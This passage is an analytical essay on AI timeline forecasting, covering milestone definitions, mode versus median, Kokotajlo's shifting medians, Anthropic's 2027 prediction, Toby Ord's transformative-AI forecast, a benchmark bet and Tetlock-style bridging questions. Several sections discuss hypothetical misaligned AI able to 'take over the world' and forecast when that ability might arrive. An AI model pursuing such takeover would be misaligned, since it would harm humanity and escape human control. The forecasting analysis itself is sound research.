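Changing the uplift needed for AC from 20x to 32x delays the forecast by less than four months. The group prefers uplift to time horizons mainly because of this low sensitivity, since nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have. In 2025 Lifland thought an SC would need a time horizon of 10 years on METR's kind of tasks, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. With the doubling time of 4.5 months that they assumed, this 80-fold difference alone shifts the forecast by about 28 months.

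Forecasters also disagree about whether time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. Lifland expects each doubling to take less time than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter that controls how doubling times change could move the AI Futures Model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

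Uplift is harder to measure than time horizon. METR can find an AI's time horizon by giving it tasks, whereas estimates of current uplift range from 1.04x to 4x. The group has accepted a less certain starting point in exchange for a clearer endpoint, which seems reasonable because better studies could reduce that uncertainty.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have sometimes disagreed about what AC requires, even though they use the same definition. The definition calls for an AI that matches the human coders, but doesn't specify how to work out what that would take. In a note for the AI Futures Project, Lifland said that Kokotajlo thought a less reliable AI would qualify. Kokotajlo also thought the tasks it had to automate were shorter, partly because they counted time differently for work that many people do in parallel.

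### Mode, median and conditions

A date can mislead even when the milestone is well defined. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later.

The mode and the median often differ in timeline forecasts, because a milestone can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive decades later. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

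A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* called the title *AI 2027* very odd, since the forecasters' medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and said their warning would look false just before people needed it. A reply pointed out that the people who wrote the scenario had modal (single most likely) years of roughly 2027, and that the 2033 median came from forecasters who hadn't written it. The reply is accurate, but most people won't interpret a year in a title as a mode.

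Journalists had the same problem when the group published its new model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists errors in coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and others. Several articles compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Some articles also implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

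Several outlets also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but the site was using Lifland's inputs. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

The website's date was also a model's output, which can differ from what the forecaster believes. In January 2026, Lifland's overall median for AC was about 1.5 years later than his model's, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes and leave out possible data shortages. His overall median for TED-AI was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model left out the ways AI could speed up chip development and the wider economy. Also, running a model once with every input at its median does not always give the same date as running it many times with varied inputs and taking the median result.

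The forecasts' conditions were unclear too. In August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors admitted that they had never properly settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supporting documents implied the first, but some of the group had been predicting the second. They decided that all their forecasts would now assume that AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible".

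They consider this more informative than guessing how much governments might intervene, and it does separate a technical question from a political one. But it makes the forecasts harder to score. If a government restricts AI in 2027 and no SAR appears that year, the November forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and people may disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial" enough to count.

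### Kokotajlo's changing forecasts

The January 2026 post also traces Kokotajlo's median for "AGI" back to 2018. The table gives some of the entries and the event he was forecasting each time.

| Forecast made | What he was forecasting | "AGI" median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines matching human intelligence (30% by 2040) | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | HLMI (40% by 2040) | 2050 |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" (about 50% by 2030) | 2030 |
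| November 2023 | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 |

The median falls by 20 years during 2020, when the event also changes from HLMI to a point of no return, after which people could do little to change the outcome. That point could come well before machines do every task better than people, so some of the fall probably reflects the change of milestone. The first two medians are also rough guesses based on a single probability. A 30% chance by 2040 is compatible with a median of 2070, but also with 2060 or 2100. The AI Futures Project qualifies both medians with "maybe", and says Kokotajlo understood the 2018 question to mean something like TED-AI.

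The entries for 2023 and 2026 are easier to compare because both are about automating nearly all remote jobs, so the later median very likely reflects a real change of mind. The table also supports the claim that his timelines are much shorter than they were in 2018, since it is hard to see how wording alone could account for 40 years. But it can't show how much he changed his mind in 2020. For that, he would have had to forecast the same event twice, not just name a milestone each time.

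### Anthropic's "country of geniuses"

A forecast can also become more precise after someone else has made it. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Anthropic often calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, set out to make the prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do all of the following, with little or no human help:

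- advance AI research at least as fast as human researchers would
- do the remote work of scientific research at any given company or lab in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously wasn't capable of these things by the start of July 2027. This was a generous deadline, as he thought "early 2027" more naturally meant the first third of the year. He also had to guess the probability, because Anthropic wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge as soon as" in another. He settled on about 50%, and noted that one failed 50% forecast is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

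Greenblatt also worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before 2027, so that its forecast could be checked earlier. He compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to fit the earlier date and concluded that AI should be making research engineers almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and 5 times as fast by September. He himself expected AI to make them about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year. In late 2025 he gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, and said he would raise this to perhaps 15% if the June prediction came true.

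He originally expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times as long on tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raises the figure to around 20 times and expects faster progress in 2026 than he did before. The 6% estimate predates this revision. But powerful AI would also have to do work that is hard to check, so the revision doesn't show that Anthropic was right.

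METR's estimate from November is a bigger challenge to Greenblatt's original view. It implies that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, a gain he had suggested might require engineers to work 10 times as fast. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and some of the gain may come from AI's help with other parts of research, but his forecast that engineers would work 1.75 times as fast now looks much too low.

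The SAR in the new forecast for 2027 is still much less capable than the powerful AI Anthropic predicted. Greenblatt placed powerful AI above even the SAR in *AI 2027*, which had to outnumber the best human researchers 30 to 1 and work 30 times as fast. The current version only has to match those researchers. An SAR could therefore arrive in the spring of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think possible, and Anthropic's prediction could still turn out to be wrong in July.

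## What a tightly defined milestone can miss

Toby Ord accepts much of the case against "AGI". In his March 2026 Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, he adds that even one person's definition may be too vague to settle which year AI met it. But he thinks vague terms can still be worth forecasting, and some of his reasons count against milestones whose main virtue is being easy to check.

### Hikers in a cloud

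Ord imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds and talk about how it would feel to stand inside a cloud or look down on one. After many hours of climbing, they notice a faint haze. It thickens until they can see only 10 meters ahead, then 9, then 8, and later it thins out again. They can't name the moment they entered or left the cloud, but they were still right to rope together for the walk through it and to bring cameras for the view from above.

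In this comparison, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Toner also compares AGI to a cloud, but to explain why the term is no longer useful. She and Ord disagree less than this suggests, because Ord concedes that vague concepts help much less near their boundaries, and he thinks AI may already be near the boundary of AGI. A February article in *Nature* argued that current frontier AI should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher, but he considers the matter debatable. His defense of vague terms therefore works better for more distant events than for AGI.

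His own forecast is about one of those. The threshold he cares about is the point at which AI can cause dramatic changes to civilization, and he gives three examples:

- AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals people did not intend.
- AI has made 50% of people permanently unemployable.
- AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

He calls this transformative AI. For his forecast, he defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

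With a range that wide, a fuzzy boundary makes little difference to most plans. Ord considers whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of coming first, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. If a looser reading of his definition raised that chance to 1 in 4, the book would keep 75%, and hardly anyone who wanted to write it before would change their mind. The vagueness would matter much more to two people trying to settle a bet.

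### An objection and two replies

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Ord's three examples differ significantly and that each is vague. The commenter said people might argue for years about whether AI "could take over", as they have about AGI, and that it is unclear what makes someone permanently unemployable rather than just unemployed. The commenter also cited Ord's own concession to predict that these milestones would become less useful as AI got close to them.

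LessWrong users who discussed *Broad Timelines* also had trouble with the examples. One said a principled forecast would need three separate probability distributions, and expected AI to become able to take over years after it had met the other two conditions. Another thought the gap would be far shorter. If AI had made half of people unemployable and doubled technological progress, this user argued, AIs would probably be doing the conceptual side of AI research more than 100 times as fast as people do. They could then do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, which the user thought would be enough, with a month of retraining, to reach wildly superhuman AI.

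The first user became less sure, but still found it plausible that AI could do most paid work for a few years without matching people at everything. The two disagree about how AI will develop, and a single forecast for "something like" all three examples would have hidden this. There was also some confusion about which 50% of people Ord meant. About a quarter of the world's labor force worked in farming in 2019, and most people leave the labor force for good anyway when they retire.

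Ord agreed that his examples were vague and could happen at different times. But he knew of no crisp definition that would help him estimate the deadline for useful work, such as solving alignment or pausing AI development. He argued that a forecaster who had a date for a checkable milestone, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, would still have to forecast how that milestone relates to the deadline. The date would also depend heavily on how hard the last 1% of jobs are to automate. People may insist on a human for some of those jobs because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have no bearing on when alignment has to be solved.

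The point about the last 1% is easier to answer, because the problem is the 99% threshold rather than precision itself. The TED-AI test uses a threshold of 95% of remote jobs, and a forecaster worried about odd cases could set a lower one. The need for a further forecast is a more serious problem, because it remains whatever percentage is chosen.

Ord's own definition has the same problem. It requires two conditions, so AI doesn't meet it until the later one is satisfied. If AI became able to take over before it doubled the pace of research, the deadline for alignment would pass before the event he is forecasting, and 2038 would be too late a date to plan around.

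### Working through the second forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to take over, and starts from the remote-jobs milestone because it is easier to check. She gives the milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2030, 50% in 2034 and 25% in 2042. She thinks the ability to take over has a 25% chance of arriving two years before the milestone, a 50% chance of arriving two years after it, and a 25% chance of arriving eight years after it. Multiplying the probabilities gives the table below, which shows when AI becomes able to take over in each case.

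| Remote-jobs milestone | Two years before it (25%) | Two years after it (50%) | Eight years after it (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (25%) | 2028 (6.25%) | 2032 (12.5%) | 2038 (6.25%) |
| 2034 (50%) | 2032 (12.5%) | 2036 (25%) | 2042 (12.5%) |
| 2042 (25%) | 2040 (6.25%) | 2044 (12.5%) | 2050 (6.25%) |

Her dates for the milestone span 12 years, while her dates for the event she cares about span 22, from 2028 to 2050. Her median is 2034 for the milestone and 2036 for the event. She also gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to take over before it reaches the milestone, in which case anyone waiting for the milestone as a warning would get none.

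The table assumes that the length of the gap is independent of when the milestone arrives, which is doubtful. Fast progress might both bring the milestone forward and shorten the gap. In the extreme case, a 2030 milestone always goes with the two-year lead and a 2042 milestone with the eight-year delay. The range is still 2028 to 2050, but the chance of 2028 rises from about 6% to 25%.

The second forecast usually widens the range of possible dates, but it can also narrow it. If AI could do office work in 2030, the world might have few robots and data centers, and AI might need eight more years before it could take over. By 2042, companies might have built most of what it needed. If the 2030 milestone goes with the eight-year delay and the 2042 milestone with the two-year lead, the possible dates are 2036, 2038 and 2040, a range of four years.

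Ord is right that the second forecast takes work, and it is easy to get wrong. But a direct forecast of the deadline depends on the same facts about robots and research speed. If the forecaster gives only the final date, readers can't tell which part of her reasoning they disagree with.

People often skip the second forecast and rely on the milestone's name instead. Ord promises to show what definition other forecasters are using, but in the text he introduces the Metaculus forecast simply as an estimate of when "AGI will be developed". He also reports that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, again without mentioning a Turing test or a model car. A reader could easily take these figures to be about AI that can replace all knowledge workers, but the Metaculus questions are not about that.

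### A bet on seven milestones

Barnett, who wrote one of those questions, has lost money on precise milestones. In April 2022 a post claimed that there was a better than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. Tamay Besiroglu is another AI researcher. They bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

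- An AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS on its first attempt.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- An AI company trains a single model on hardware worth $1 billion, or with more than 10³⁰ calculations.
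- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They wrote detailed resolution criteria for each. In a dispute about the robot, for example, they would email the lead researcher and ask whether it qualified.

Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, and Besiroglu conceded that December. By then Barnett had looked at the tests more closely and estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation. MATH had seemed hard partly because the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. In APPS, an incorrect program could pass all the checks. He still suspected that they had been fundamentally right about only one of the seven predictions, the dishwashing robot.

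Soon after offering the bet, Barnett said there was "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. After conceding, he gave two sets of dates. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought the lost bet should make Barnett expect extremely dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, but he didn't agree. The benchmark results were relevant, since his median for radical transformation had also moved by more than 20 years, but they didn't show that the post was right.

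AGI could also have arrived without the milestones being met. One critic noted that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Others complained about a second version of the bet, which ran until 2030 at odds of 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor. To accept it, a person had to be more than 75% sure that at least two of the events would happen, although the post had given its own claim a probability of only a little over 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give these a much higher one. How much higher depends on how the milestones relate to dangerous AI, and nobody had made that second forecast.

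A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2025 that choosing a bad measure for a concept like intelligence is worse than having no measure at all. Someone who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day, for example, understands happiness less well than before. The writer added that a calculator would count as superintelligent on the wrong benchmark.

This seems right when people use the concept's name for the measure, as Metaculus does with "AGI". It is less convincing when the measure keeps its own name. There is nothing wrong with a forecast of MATH scores unless people treat it as a forecast of something else. The writer also relied on a measure, ARC-AGI-2. The best models scored below 5% on it at the time, and the writer thought several more years of low scores would indicate slow progress. GPT-6 Astra has since scored at least 62.7% on the next version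 of the test. Without a benchmark, it would be much harder to tell that progress has been fast on the kind of problem the writer cared about.

### Clusters and bridging questions

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, describes the same difficulty in geopolitics as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question passes the clairvoyance test and has a clear answer by a set date. A relevant question is about something policymakers worry about, such as whether the eurozone is stable. Rigorous questions tend to be about small things, such as Spanish bond yields, which alone reveal little about the eurozone's future. Tetlock mentions critics who compare tournaments to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

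Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of rigorous questions about one big issue. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters could predict clashes over contested islands, disputes over fishing rights, drone sales and defense spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event might be a brief response to something particular, so even several of them would not show that China was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they might not, but thought they would still change the probability that it was. He would also like people on each side of a debate to propose questions and say beforehand how much a given answer would change their minds.

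A cluster of questions works badly if they all measure the same thing. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another. The milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's cluster were too closely related. Four of the seven were academic tests, and a model that improved on one would probably improve on the others. Since two events were enough to lose the bet, one good language model could decide it without any progress on robots or cars.

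A LessWrong user suggested dating transformative AI by a cluster of events, as historians date the end of the Middle Ages. Historians use events such as the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible in 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's theses in 1517, which average out at about 1480. That average is good enough for a textbook, but the four events span 64 years, and someone who needs a deadline would care a great deal about which came first.

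A bridging question asks about the link between a milestone and what matters, so it turns the second forecast into a question of its own. Karger and colleagues arrange such questions in a tree. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, there is a 50% chance that AI will score above 70% on APPS by 2030. If it does, there is a 45% chance that annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045, compared with 10% if it doesn't. The last step is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070:

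| APPS score by 2030 | Growth above 15% | Growth below 15% | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 20% | 8% | 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4% |
| Below 70% | 5% | 1% | 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4% |

On these numbers, the benchmark result changes the chance of catastrophe almost tenfold, while an unrelated result, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, would not change it.

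Karger and colleagues score each branching question with an evidence ratio, which is the difference between forecasters' average predictions in the "yes" and "no" branches, divided by how much forecasters typically disagree within each branch. In the example, the average predictions for growth are 45% and 10%. If the standard deviation among forecasters is 10 percentage points in both branches, the ratio is 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5, but if it is 35 points, the ratio is 1.

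A high ratio means forecasters agree the question is informative, but they could all be wrong. The tree starts from the APPS benchmark, which Barnett later found a program could pass with incorrect code. Forecasters who didn't know this would give the question a high ratio and then learn much less from the answer than they expected.

Bridging questions are only a partial remedy. Any fault in the starting milestone also affects them, as in the Metaculus question on the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, whose starting point depends on performance in an Atari game. They also take a long time to resolve, because the gap can't begin until the first milestone arrives. The endpoint has to be checkable too, so it may be something like economic growth, which still isn't the deadline for solving alignment.

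Forecasters can keep a vague endpoint if they predict people's judgments about it. Tetlock describes asking them whether a panel of experts will conclude, at the end of the following year, that Russia has become more aggressive. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about its panel's vote on AI works in much the same way. Karger and colleagues go further with reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of highly accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer. The teams find out within days how well they did, even when the question is about 2070. Karger and colleagues had earlier found that forecasters who predicted each other's answers were often as accurate as those who predicted the events directly, but researchers could check this only for events that happened soon enough to observe. Two teams that shared a mistaken idea of how a benchmark relates to catastrophe would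 still score very well, because they would predict each other's answers accurately.
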